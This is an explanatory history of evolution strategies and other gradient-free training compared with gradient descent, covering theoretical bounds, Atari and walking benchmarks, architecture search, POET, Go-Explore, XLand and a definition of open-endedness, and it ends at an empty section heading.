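*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) shows that algorithms that see only pairs of noisy scores cannot match gradient descent on convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no false bottoms, unless they score many directions per step. With gradients, the error remaining after k steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. With one pair of scores per step, it shrinks at best in proportion to √(d/k), where d is the number of parameters, so reaching the same accuracy takes about d times as many steps. Scoring m directions per step changes the penalty to a factor of √(1 + d/m) in the error, so the algorithm matches gradient descent only when m is about as large as d.

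They also proved that, on the hardest functions in the class, no algorithm that receives the same pairs of scores can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor. If the algorithm can score only one candidate on each sample of data, the number of steps can grow even faster, with the square of d.

Nesterov had already proved an upper bound with the same dependence on d, showing that simple random search usually needs at most d times as many steps as the standard gradient method. The published version, written with Vladimir Spokoiny (2017), has the same result.

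Duchi and colleagues note that if each component of a gradient took as much computation as one score, the two approaches would need the same amount overall. Gradient descent is more efficient because backpropagation produces a billion components with about as much computation as three scores, not because scores are inherently a wasteful source of information.

These bounds describe the worst case, though, and a neural network's loss is not convex. They rule out a general-purpose search that matches gradients on every problem, but a particular problem can be much easier than the worst case.

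### Where the argument holds and where it weakens

The case for gradients is strongest in pretraining. A model that reads a passage of 4,000 tokens makes 4,000 predictions, and one backward pass uses the errors in all of them. ES would reduce the same passage to a single score for each copy of the model. A 2025 experiment that pretrained a small language model this way used populations of up to a million.

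The gap between ES and gradient descent shrinks when only a few directions matter. The calculation above assumed that every direction was equally curved, so random movement in any direction did harm. Suppose instead that fitness depends on only 100 combinations of the billion weights and is flat in all other directions. Noise in the flat directions then does no harm, and the factor that shortens the step falls to 1 + 101/30, or about 4.4. ES would need roughly 90 times as much computation as exact gradient descent, rather than 670 million times as much. Fine-tuning seems to be closer to this case, since large pretrained models tolerate big random changes to their weights, which is why 30 perturbations can be enough to improve them.

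Reinforcement learning (RL) removes another part of the advantage, because there the gradient is an estimate too. Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, compared varying the actions, as ordinary RL does, with varying the weights, as ES does. They proved upper limits on the number of samples each approach needs to get within a tolerance e of a point where the gradient is zero:

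- varying the weights: proportional to d²/e³
- varying the actions: proportional to p²H⁴/e⁴

Here d is again the number of weights, p is the number of values that make up an action, and H, the horizon, is the number of actions in an episode. The limit for varying the actions does not include d, because backpropagation calculates exactly how each weight affects the actions. It does include H to the fourth power. When a reward depends on a thousand actions, it is hard to tell which of them produced it. Varying the weights avoids this difficulty, since the whole episode gets a single score.

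The experiments fit the theory. In one, a network with 21,840 weights guessed handwritten digits and received only +1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one. Each episode was a single guess, and varying the guesses worked better than varying the weights. In the other, small linear controllers moved two simulated bodies, a swimmer and a running "half-cheetah". Varying the actions worked better in short episodes, but varying the weights became clearly better as episodes grew to 200 steps.

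Ignoring the tolerance and the constants, the two limits are equal when d = pH². For a billion weights and a one-number action, this happens at a horizon of about 32,000 steps. This is a rough guide, because both formulas are upper limits, so either method may do better, and because the theory assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses among discrete tokens. Still, it suggests that ES has better prospects on long tasks with a single reward at the end than on short questions.

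The last weakness concerns communication time more than computation. Machines training a network together by gradient descent have to combine their gradients at every step, and for a billion weights stored in two bytes each, one gradient takes up two gigabytes. ES workers can exchange only scores, because shared random seeds let them regenerate one another's noise. The software behind *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* reduces each pair of scores to better, worse or equal and packs five such results into a byte. A worker that has tested 10,000 copies therefore sends about a kilobyte, whatever the size of the model.

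This makes it easier to spread the work over distant or poorly connected machines. But a thousand machines can shorten the wait at most a thousandfold, and the total computation stays the same, so they help very little in the 670-million case.

### Why dense noise wastes a GPU

ES has another disadvantage that operation counts don't show. A modern graphics processor (GPU) calculates far faster than it can fetch numbers from memory. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip, can do about 1,000 trillion low-precision operations a second but can fetch only 3.35 trillion bytes, so it has to do about 300 operations for every byte to run at full speed.

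Ordinary use of a model meets this target because the chip loads a weight matrix once and applies it to hundreds of inputs together. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* calculates that, for a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, a batch of 324 inputs is enough to keep the chip fully occupied. If ES sends each input to a different noisy copy of the model, the chip needs a separate matrix for each input and uses every number in it only once. It then does less than one operation per byte and spends almost all its time waiting for data, whatever the batch size.

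Researchers could avoid this by testing each noisy copy on several hundred inputs. Earlier work on language models did so, with about a hundred copies per update and hundreds of answers from each. The drawback is that they can then test fewer different copies, and the error formula gives a larger error when the number of copies, N, is small.

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* describes a method called EGGROLL, which draws one random number for each row of the matrix and one for each column. The noise for each weight is the product of its row's number and its column's number. For the matrix above, a copy's noise takes 16,384 numbers, whereas independent noise would take 67 million. All the copies can share the original matrix, and each adds its own small correction. A batch of 352 inputs, each with its own noise, keeps the chip fully occupied, and testing a population runs at up to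 91 per cent of the speed of ordinary use.

Kaya and Hashemi calculate that, for a matrix 4,096 wide, such structured noise raises the expected squared error of the estimate by only 0.098 per cent. EGGROLL therefore removes most of the hardware penalty. The (d + 1)/N term remains because each copy still yields only one score.

### The compute that biological evolution used

Biological evolution is the best-known search that worked from scores alone, and it produced human intelligence. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation evolution used, as one of several reference points for forecasting when developers might train a transformative AI system. Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons, roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, by the combined activity of all nervous systems alive at a typical moment, roughly 10²⁵ operations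 a second, to get about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra estimated that a single human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations from birth to adulthood.

Engineers might need fewer than the estimated 10⁴¹ operations. Most of those operations took place in tiny animals such as worms. Natural selection also rewarded survival and reproduction, which intelligence only sometimes helped, while engineers could select for intelligence directly.

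The total may also be too low. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that observers will always find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if the same process fails almost everywhere else, so we can't infer from Earth's history how lucky our ancestors were. The total also leaves out the computation needed to simulate an environment for the animals to live in.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, made a more basic objection in 2021, arguing that the computation one process used is a poor guide to how much a very different process will need. Figures for language models support this. The largest K2-Horizon model has 379 billion weights and trained on 17 trillion tokens before post-training. At six operations per weight for each token, that is about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, or fewer if only some of the weights are active at a time. This is less than a thousand-trillionth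 of Cotra's figure for evolution. The comparison overstates gradient descent's efficiency, however, because the model learned from text by people whose brains evolution had already produced.

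## 2017 to 2020: evolution is tested at scale

Until 2017 most researchers assumed that evolution stopped working on networks with more than about 10,000 weights. That year OpenAI used evolution strategies (ES) to train networks with more than a million weights, and a group at Uber then used a genetic algorithm to train networks with four million. Over the next three years researchers ran evolution and gradient methods on the same tasks and compared the resources each one used.

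### ES on Atari games and simulated walkers

Tim Salimans and four colleagues at OpenAI tried ES on two standard tests of reinforcement learning (RL). In one, a network plays Atari video games from the screen's pixels. In the other, it controls simulated bodies that have to balance, swim, hop or walk.

The Atari experiments compared ES with A3C, a DeepMind method that plays many copies of a game in parallel and estimates gradients from the rewards. ES played a billion frames of each of 51 games, about three times the 320 million that A3C had used. Both needed about the same amount of neural network computation, because ES has no backward pass and doesn't learn a separate prediction of future reward. On 720 processor cores rented from Amazon, ES took about an hour to train per game, whereas A3C's published results had taken a day. ES scored higher than A3C in 23 games and lower in 28. The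 gaps were often huge in both directions. ES scored 11,200 in Kangaroo against 106 for A3C, and 9.5 in Breakout against 552.

ES matched the final performance of TRPO, another gradient-based RL method, on all six tasks with simulated bodies, using between 0.3 and 7.9 times as much simulated experience. The hardest task was teaching a humanoid to walk. ES took about 11 hours on one machine with 18 cores, on a par with other RL methods, and ten minutes on 80 machines with 1,440 cores in total. Total compute rose only from about 200 core-hours to 240. ES could keep that many cores busy because its workers exchange only scores.

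The extra experience was easy to collect because it came from simulators, which can run as many copies of a game as there are processors. A physical robot has to carry out every trial in real time, so a method that needs several times as many trials is much less attractive for robots.

Some humanoids trained with ES learned to walk sideways or backwards, which never happened with TRPO. In Pong, ES learned about equally fast whether the network chose an action on every frame or on every fourth frame. That fits the theory that learning with ES is not slowed when a reward depends on a long series of actions, though Pong is only one easy game. But random changes to DeepMind's standard Atari network often produced a player that pressed the same button whatever was on the screen, so every copy scored alike and ES had nothing to learn from. Salimans's team had to rescale the signals inside the network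 to make it more sensitive to the picture.

### A plain genetic algorithm with four million weights

ES averages over all its noisy copies, so one can describe it as roughly following the gradient. In December 2017, Uber AI Labs asked whether evolution without any averaging would also work on large networks. Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, who had developed much of novelty search and quality-diversity, worked there.

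Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, used a very simple genetic algorithm. It kept a population of 1,000 networks, each with over four million weights, and made each child by adding a little random noise to every weight of a single high-scoring parent. The best network passed unchanged into the next generation. To save memory, the software stored each network as the list of random seeds that produced its mutations, which took a few thousand bytes.

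They compared it on 13 Atari games with A3C, ES and DQN, DeepMind's version of Q-learning for deep networks. They also ran a control that generated random networks for the same number of frames and kept the best one. These are the scores for five of the games:

| Game | DQN | A3C | ES | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 4,536 | 1,164 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 969 | 488 |
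| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 3,790 | 1,099 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 798 | 503 |
| Assault | 4,280 | 5,475 | 1,674 | 714 | 649 |

Across the 13 games, A3C had the best score in four, and DQN, ES and the genetic algorithm had the best score in three each. The genetic algorithm took about four hours on one powerful desktop computer, compared with about four days for A3C and seven to ten days for DQN. However, DQN learned from 200 million frames, a fifth as many as the genetic algorithm. The comparison also used the original 2015 version of DQN, which researchers had since improved a good deal.

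Random search, included as a control, beat DQN and ES on three games each and A3C on six. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between moving icebergs to build an igloo, less than an hour of random search found a network that built the igloo and walked into it. That network had a median score of 3,170 over 200 fresh games, about four times DQN's average after a week or more of training. So a few Atari games were easy enough to do well on by luck, and a win on them is weak evidence that a method can train large networks. The genetic algorithm did better than random search on every game, and significantly better on nine, so selection improved its results.

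The genetic algorithm also did badly on the humanoid walking task, where it took about 15 times as long as ES to reach a slightly worse result. Such and colleagues could not explain this, given that genetic algorithms had done well on walking robots before.

Their other experiment repeated Lehman and Stanley's deceptive maze with a network that saw the maze as an image. Novelty search trained a network of four million weights to solve it, about a thousand times as large as any it had trained before. The genetic algorithm that selected for closeness to the goal got stuck in a dead end, and ES, DQN and a relative of A3C also failed. Such and colleagues acknowledged that they gave the gradient methods none of the exploration techniques that might have helped them.

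### How many copies it takes to follow the gradient

In *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) measured how well ES approximates the gradient, using a network with 3.3 million weights. They tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where backpropagation gives the exact gradient for each batch of images. The same measurement isn't possible on games, because nobody can calculate the exact gradient of a game score.

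With 10,000 noisy copies per update, the estimate had a correlation of only 3.9 per cent with the exact gradient. Even so, after 2,000 updates the network classified 96.99 per cent of the test digits correctly, against 98.69 per cent with ordinary gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent is also imprecise, because it uses a small batch of images at a time. The exact gradients for two random batches had a correlation of 39 per cent.

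Zhang and colleagues then asked how many copies ES would need to match gradient descent. Training with populations of hundreds of thousands took too much computation, so they used a substitute, gradient descent with random noise added to lower the correlation to a chosen level. At a correlation of 3.9 per cent, the substitute's learning curve was almost identical to that of real ES. At 20 per cent, it reached 98.99 per cent accuracy after 40,000 updates, while plain gradient descent reached 99.11 per cent. They counted this as parity, and found that ES needed about 274,000 copies per update to reach that correlation.

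For 3.3 million weights, the error formula for mirrored pairs of copies gives the same results, with a correlation of 3.9 per cent from 5,000 pairs and 20 per cent from 137,000 pairs. An exact gradient step takes about as much computation as running the network three times, so on this task ES needed roughly 90,000 times as much computation per update to keep pace. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the extra work was "clearly unwarranted" where the exact gradient is available, and that ES had better prospects in RL, where it is not.

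ES eventually reached 99 per cent on MNIST, which no evolutionary method had done before. That took 50,000 copies per update and a much smaller network, with 28,938 weights. Testing each copy on its own random selection of images also helped, raising accuracy from 96.99 to 97.44 per cent with the original network and 10,000 copies.

### ES as a search for robust regions

On MNIST the noise was very small. When it is larger, ES optimizes the average score of noisy copies of a set of weights, while gradient descent optimizes the score of the weights themselves, so the two methods can find very different weights.

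*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) illustrated this with simulated landscapes that have only two weights. One has a ring of high scores around a hole where the score is zero. With large noise, ES settles in the middle of the hole because its copies land on the ring all around it. With tiny noise, it stops at the edge of the hole, as gradient descent does. In another landscape, the score rises along a path that steadily narrows. Gradient descent follows the path to the end, but ES with large noise stops early because too many of its copies would fall off. A third landscape has a gap with no slope, which ES with large noise can cross because some of its copies land on the far side.

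To see whether the same thing happened in a real task, Lehman and colleagues took ten humanoid controllers each from ES, the genetic algorithm and TRPO. All had about 167,000 weights and walked about equally well. The team made 1,000 copies of each with noise added to the weights and measured how much of the original score the median copy kept. The ES controllers kept significantly more than either of the other groups. ES had an obvious advantage because it had trained with exactly this amount of noise. The genetic algorithm had used noise only about a ninth as large, and its controllers were less robust than TRPO's, even though TRPO adds no noise to weights.

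A network that tolerates small changes to its weights should also still work when stored at lower precision, and it might perform better in unfamiliar situations. Lehman and colleagues raised both possibilities but tested neither.

### Random search as a control

In 2018, Mania, Guy and Recht at Berkeley found in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* that much simpler methods could do as well as ES on the walking tasks. They replaced the neural network with a single matrix, which multiplies the body's sensor readings to give its movements. They trained the matrix with mirrored random noise, much as ES does, but divided each step by the spread of the scores, put the sensor readings on a common scale, and ignored the noise directions that had produced the worst results.

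The table shows what each method needed to reach the usual target of 6,000 points on the humanoid.

| Method | Processor cores | Time | Core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES, one machine | 18 | 11 hours | 198 |
| ES, 80 machines | 1,440 | 10 minutes | 240 |
| Random search on a matrix | 48 | 21 minutes or less in half of 100 runs | 17 or less |

That is about one-fifteenth of the computation that ES used. Random search also needed 5 to 23 times fewer simulated steps than ES on the four tasks where Mania and colleagues could compare them. Results against gradient-based RL were mixed. After ten million steps on the half-cheetah task, random search scored 5,024 points and SAC, a newer gradient-based method, scored about 11,500. On the hopper and the two-legged walker, random search scored slightly higher than SAC.

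Mania and colleagues also pointed out flaws in the test. The humanoid gets 5 points for every step in which it doesn't fall over, so one that stands still for 1,000 steps scores almost 5,000. Earlier work had used thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280 for this task. Some humanoids trained by random search hopped on one leg. Researchers also usually ran each method only three to six times, too few to show how much the results depended on luck. In 100 runs per task, random search succeeded about 70 per cent of the time on most bodies but only 20 per cent on the two-legged walker.

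If a single matrix can do these tasks, success on them is weak evidence that ES can train deep networks. The small number of weights also gave evolution an unusual advantage. *Exploration in Action Space* (2020) gives an example in which random search has to explore 6,000 dimensions if it varies the actions but only 17 if it varies the weights.

### Evolving the design of image classifiers

Evolution had a better chance at designing networks, because backpropagation cannot directly choose a network's layers. In neural architecture search, an algorithm proposes designs, backpropagation trains a network built to each design, and the trained network's accuracy is the design's score.

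Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, evolved image classifiers at Google. They fixed the overall layout of the network as a stack of repeated blocks and searched for the contents of two kinds of block. The algorithm kept a population of 100 trained networks. In each round it picked 25 at random, took the most accurate as the parent, and changed either one operation in its design or where one connection started. It trained the child, added it to the population and removed the oldest member. Most evolutionary algorithms would remove the worst member instead. Removing the oldest stops a network that scored well by luck from producing offspring indefinitely, so a design lasts only if its descendants also train well.

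Real and colleagues ran an evolutionary search five times, each time training 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs for about seven days (3,150 GPU-days). They gave RL and random search the same number of attempts. Evolution improved faster than RL at the start and ended at about the same accuracy, and both did better than random search.

The best design, AmoebaNet-A, was the first evolved image classifier to beat those designed by people. With about 87 million weights, its first choice of label was right for 82.8 per cent of ImageNet pictures, while the best comparable human design, with 80 million weights, scored 81.5 per cent. Two designs found by other automatic searches scored 82.7 and 82.9 per cent. Real and colleagues then enlarged AmoebaNet-A to 469 million weights and reached 83.9 per cent, a record at the time. The record depended both on the better block that evolution had produced and on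 training a much bigger network by gradient descent.

### DARTS and the cost of separate training runs

Four months later, *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) showed that gradient descent could choose the design too. Suppose a connection could be a small filter, a large filter or an averaging step. An evolutionary search picks one and trains the network to see how well it performs. DARTS runs all three and adds up their outputs in adjustable proportions, say 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss has a slope with respect to each proportion, so gradient descent can adjust them. DARTS alternates between improving the weights on one half of the data and the proportions on the other half. It then keeps the operations with the largest proportions and trains the resulting network from scratch.

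The table compares the results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories that all these searches used.

| Search method | Design | GPU-days of search | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | AmoebaNet-A | 3,150 | 3.12 |
| Evolution | AmoebaNet-B | 3,150 | 2.55 |
| RL | NASNet-A | 2,000 | 2.83 |
| RL with shared weights | ENAS | 0.5 | 2.89 |
| Gradient descent | DARTS | 4 | 2.76 |
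| Random search | – | 4 | 3.29 |

DARTS came close to matching the best evolved design with about an eight-hundredth of the GPU time. This slightly overstates the saving, because it leaves out one GPU-day for choosing between four runs and 1.5 for the final training, and DARTS ran on newer, faster GPUs than Real and colleagues used. Its design also did worse than the evolved ones when Liu and colleagues transferred it to ImageNet, with an error rate of 26.7 per cent against 25.5 per cent for AmoebaNet-A at a similar size. Even so, none of these caveats comes close to accounting for a gap of several hundredfold in GPU time.

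Gradients were not the only reason search became faster, though. ENAS used RL, which treats each design as a black box just as evolution does, but it needed only half a GPU-day because its candidates shared one set of weights instead of each being trained from scratch. Evolution can share weights too, as Real and colleagues acknowledged. The 3,150 GPU-days went mainly to 20,000 separate training runs. Random search also did surprisingly well, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign that much of the quality came from the human choice of which blocks the search could build.

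### The Evolved Transformer's carbon footprint

In 2019 Google researchers evolved a variant of the Transformer, which they called the Evolved Transformer. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) estimated that a search of this kind would emit about 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which journalists compared with the lifetime emissions of five cars. The estimate made architecture search a well-known example of wasteful computing.

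Two years later, Google's *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) recalculated the emissions using the hardware and data centre where Google had actually run the search, and lowered the estimate 88-fold, to about 3 tonnes. Google had an interest in a low figure, but it also had records that were not available for the first estimate. A design search also only has to be run once, since anyone can reuse the winning design.

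### Evolution rediscovers gradient descent

Another Google project put far fewer constraints on evolution. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes a search that started from empty programs, changed them at random and kept the ones that learned best on simple tasks. The search produced neural networks trained by gradient descent, even though neural networks were not built into it.

In later runs the search began with an existing learning algorithm and adapted it to the task. When the examples were easy to memorise, it produced programs resembling dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. When training had to be fast, it produced programs that lowered the learning rate over time. The problems were small, and people had already invented everything the search found. As in architecture search, evolution chose the method and gradient descent set the weights.

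### Evolution as an outer loop

That division of labour also worked for hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as the learning rate. Developers used to choose them by training many models with different settings and keeping only the best. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) proposed training the models together and using the results of each to adjust the others.

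Suppose 20 copies of a network train by gradient descent, each with its own learning rate. The software periodically compares them. Each time, a copy that is doing badly takes the weights and learning rate of one that is doing well, changes the learning rate slightly, and continues training. The best learning rate is often high early in training and lower later. The population can follow this change, whereas a conventional search looks for a single value for the whole run.

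Selection doesn't need a gradient, so it can also use the score that developers care about. Jaderberg and colleagues selected translation models directly by BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, which gradient descent can't optimise directly. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version that DeepMind used to train WaveNet, its speech-generation model. Evolution works well in this method because it searches only a handful of settings, while backpropagation trains the millions of weights.

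DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top rank of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, used a population to give its networks varied opponents. The networks first learned to imitate human players and then improved by RL in a league. A network that plays only against its latest self can forget how to beat older strategies as it learns to beat new ones, so the league stored frozen copies of earlier players and kept matching the current ones against them. It also trained some players only to find weaknesses in the main ones. The stored players resemble the archive in a quality-diversity search, but gradient descent, rather than mutation, made all the changes to the players' weights.

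### Uber closes its AI lab

In May 2020, after the pandemic had cut demand for rides, Uber laid off thousands of employees and closed Uber AI Labs. It closed the lab to save money, not because of the quality of its research, but the closure broke up the largest industrial group working on neuroevolution.

By then the field had already shifted its attention to large models trained by gradient descent. Evolution's best results had come from RL in fast simulators, often with small networks, but language models learned mostly in pretraining, where the case for gradients is strongest. Language models also benefited from scale in a way that Atari agents did not. In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI showed that a language model's loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers add weights, data and computation, which gave companies a reason to spend much more on a single training run.

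Four months later OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, over 40,000 times as many as Uber's largest evolved network. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple programs after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Researchers therefore no longer had to train a separate network for each task, as Uber had done for each Atari game. Clune had left Uber for OpenAI at the start of 2020, and Stanley and Lehman joined him there after the lab closed.

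## 2019 to 2024: open-endedness research alongside large models

While some of Uber's researchers tested evolution as a way to train weights, several were also interested in open-endedness. Researchers in this field wanted software that would keep inventing new problems as it solved the old ones, with no final goal. An optimizer, however good, stops once it has solved its problem. Natural evolution has kept going for billions of years, partly because each new species creates openings for others, as trees did for climbing plants and gazelles did for cheetahs. Novelty search had dropped the goal, but it still explored one fixed maze.

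OpenAI's scaling results made it possible to estimate how well a larger model would predict text that people had already written, but they gave no reason to expect the model to set itself new problems.

### POET's obstacle courses

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system built at Uber that designs obstacle courses while learning to cross them. A simulated two-legged walker moves over stumps, gaps, steps and rough ground. A short list of numbers describes each course, such as the height of the stumps and the width of the gaps. A network of about 2,800 weights controls the walker, which gains points for distance and loses 100 for falling. The walker solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

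POET starts with a flat course and a random network, and then repeats three operations:

- **New courses.** When a walker scores 200 on its course, POET can make altered copies of that course, for example with gaps 0.4 units wider. It tests a walker on each copy and discards the copy if the score is below 50, which means too hard, or above 300, which means too easy. Among the rest, it prefers courses unlike any it has made before. When there are more than 20 active courses, the oldest retires.
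- **Training.** Evolution strategies (ES) improve each walker on its own course, using 512 noisy copies per step.
- **Transfer.** POET regularly tries the walkers from all the other courses on each course. If one of them beats the resident walker, a copy of it takes over.

In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET moved the upright walker back to the flat course. After 3,000 iterations it scored 349 there, while the crouching walker scored 309 with the same amount of training.

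Wang and colleagues then took five courses that POET had created and solved, and used ES to train new walkers directly on each, five times per course. The best walker scored 39.6, against a pass mark of 230. Most walkers stopped at an obstacle, because trying to cross it risked the 100-point penalty. Starting on flat ground and gradually raising the difficulty to that of the target course worked better, but usually succeeded only on the easiest of three grades of course. Without transfer, POET solved none of the hardest courses.

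The comparison favours POET partly because the targets were courses it had happened to solve, and it cannot be aimed at a course chosen in advance. The budget for gradual training also matched only the steps in the target's own line of descent, not POET's work on side branches. A full POET run took ten days on 256 processor cores, or about 61,000 core-hours. That is roughly 250 times what ES had needed to teach a humanoid to walk, although one POET run solves many courses.

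### Running out of obstacles

The original POET described each course with only a few numbers, and after about 20,000 iterations it had almost stopped producing new courses worth solving. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced those numbers with a small network, evolved by NEAT, that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there, so it can produce a landscape of any shape.

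They also needed a way to tell whether any given course was new, so they ranked all the walkers by their scores on it. A walker that holds one leg high wastes energy on flat ground and comes last, but may come first among tall stumps. A course that changes the ranking therefore poses a different kind of challenge. To measure progress, they counted the courses that the system eventually solved and that had been neither too easy nor too hard for all the walkers created so far.

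This count rose almost steadily for the full 60,000 iterations, slowing a little after 30,000. Neither ES nor PPO, a standard gradient-based reinforcement learning (RL) method, could match POET by training directly on courses from the middle or end of a run. This suggests that the order of the problems mattered more than the choice between evolution and gradients. Compute use had risen to about 216,000 core-hours, and Wang and colleagues expected even this version to run out of new courses eventually, because a two-legged walker can physically cross only a limited range of landscapes.

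### Clune's three pillars

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) argued that most AI researchers follow a "manual" path, inventing the components of intelligence one at a time in the hope that somebody will eventually combine them. It proposed an AI-generating algorithm that would learn the components instead, by searching for network designs, learning the learning algorithm itself, and generating the environments in which the system learns. Clune thought generating environments was the hardest and least studied of the three, and offered POET as an early attempt.

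Engineers had spent years designing visual features by hand before learned features overtook them in 2012, and Clune expected learned designs to overtake hand-designed learning systems too. He also argued that an algorithm of this kind can work, because Darwinian evolution had already produced general intelligence.

Clune argued against rewarding intelligence directly, borrowing an example from Stanley and Lehman, who imagined breeding bacteria by their scores on IQ tests. Every bacterium would score zero, so selection could not favor any of them until the search had already produced something about as clever as a child. Clune instead suggested rewarding an environment when agents trained elsewhere learn it faster than beginners do and still have something left to learn in it.

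The generating path's weak point is that it uses computation less efficiently than the manual path. Clune conceded this, and that the manual path would probably produce more useful systems in the near to middle term, but he still thought the generating path was somewhat more likely to reach general AI first. He also acknowledged that the manual path might need only a few components rather than hundreds. Language models have developed in roughly this way, with developers still building on the Transformer and changing a few parts.

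Clune objected to calling the proposal evolutionary, since gradient descent could run the outer search as well. He also did not want researchers to dismiss the idea because of the label, since many in machine learning had decided that evolutionary methods weren't worth considering.

### Go-Explore

Storing intermediate discoveries also helped on standard benchmarks. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player may have to take hundreds of precise actions between rewards, so most RL agents learned very little. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2019) kept an archive of the situations it had reached, treating screens as the same if they matched when shrunk to an 11 × 8 grey image. It picked a stored situation, reset the game to it, explored at random from there and archived anything new. A network then learned to imitate the best sequences reliably.

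Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge, against about 11,500 for the best earlier methods. On Pitfall, where no earlier algorithm had scored above zero without a human demonstration, it averaged 59,494 when its archive of visited states also used the player's position and room. A year later, *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet et al., 2020) reported beating human scores on every previously unsolved Atari game. Resetting the game to a saved state makes this much easier, but a robot in a real building can't be reset that way.

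### XLand: generated tasks around gradient training

DeepMind built the largest system of this kind. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D world in which software varies the terrain, objects, players and goals. A goal combines simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent earns a point for each time step in which its goal is met, up to 900 per game.

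RL adjusted the agent's weights by gradient descent, while an outer loop chose the agent's training tasks. For each proposed task, the software ran ten games with the agent and ten with a player that acted at random. It kept the task only if the agent rarely scored highly but reliably beat the random player, and the random player did badly. DeepMind adjusted the thresholds during training with population based training, the evolutionary method it had already used to tune learning rates.

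Removing only this filter cut performance by about 65 per cent, and replacing the evolving population with a plain sweep over settings cut it by about 20 per cent. The final agent earned some reward on every test task that a person could have solved, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that it had never seen, though one successful moment was enough to earn reward. On 42 hand-designed tasks, the agent averaged 585 points, at least 65 per cent of the best possible score.

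In XLand, as in POET, both the agent and its tasks kept changing, but engineers had fixed the world's physics, objects and goal language. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's next agent, AdA, which trained in a larger version of XLand and learned to adapt to an unfamiliar task within a few attempts.

### A definition that depends on the observer

POET's designers counted solved courses, which makes no sense for a system that writes music or proves theorems. In 2024 Edward Hughes and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a general test in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. An observer watches a system's products one after another and tries to predict later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's expected error on product T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions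 hold:

- **Novelty:** for any t and any later product T, there is a still later product T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability:** for any product T, seeing more of the earlier products always lowers the error, so ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

One of their examples is a student reading a research lab's papers in order. With invented numbers, the student's errors might look like this:

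| Papers read so far | Error on paper 4 | Error on paper 5 | Error on paper 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The student's errors grow from left to right, so the lab's work keeps getting harder for the student to predict. They shrink from top to bottom, so reading the earlier papers improves the student's predictions. If both patterns continue, the lab is open-ended for this student.

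A television showing random static is not open-ended because it lacks novelty. A viewer who has seen one picture might have prediction errors of 5, 5 and 5 on the next three, and after a hundred pictures the errors might be 4, 4 and 4. Watching helps at first, but later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. Switching to an unrelated channel at random moments would bring surprises, but the old channels would not help the viewer predict the new one, so the television would not be learnable.

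Hughes and colleagues used the same reasoning to argue that an observer who had learned the patterns in a language model's fixed training dataset would eventually stop being surprised by its output. They accepted that a person, who cannot remember the whole dataset, may go on being surprised for a long time. They also accepted that the argument might not apply to a model that recombines ideas in its prompt, if something outside the model checks whether the results are valid.

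AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, counts as open-ended for expert players, who kept meeting moves they had not expected and improved by studying them. It learned by gradient descent while playing against itself, so a system can meet the definition without evolution. AlphaGo would not be open-ended for an observer who already knew the perfect strategy.

No experiment can show that the two conditions hold forever, so the definition also allows a system to be open-ended up to a time limit. AdA's limit was about a month of training, after which new abilities became rare. POET's supply of obstacle courses set its limit.

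### Why the research stalled

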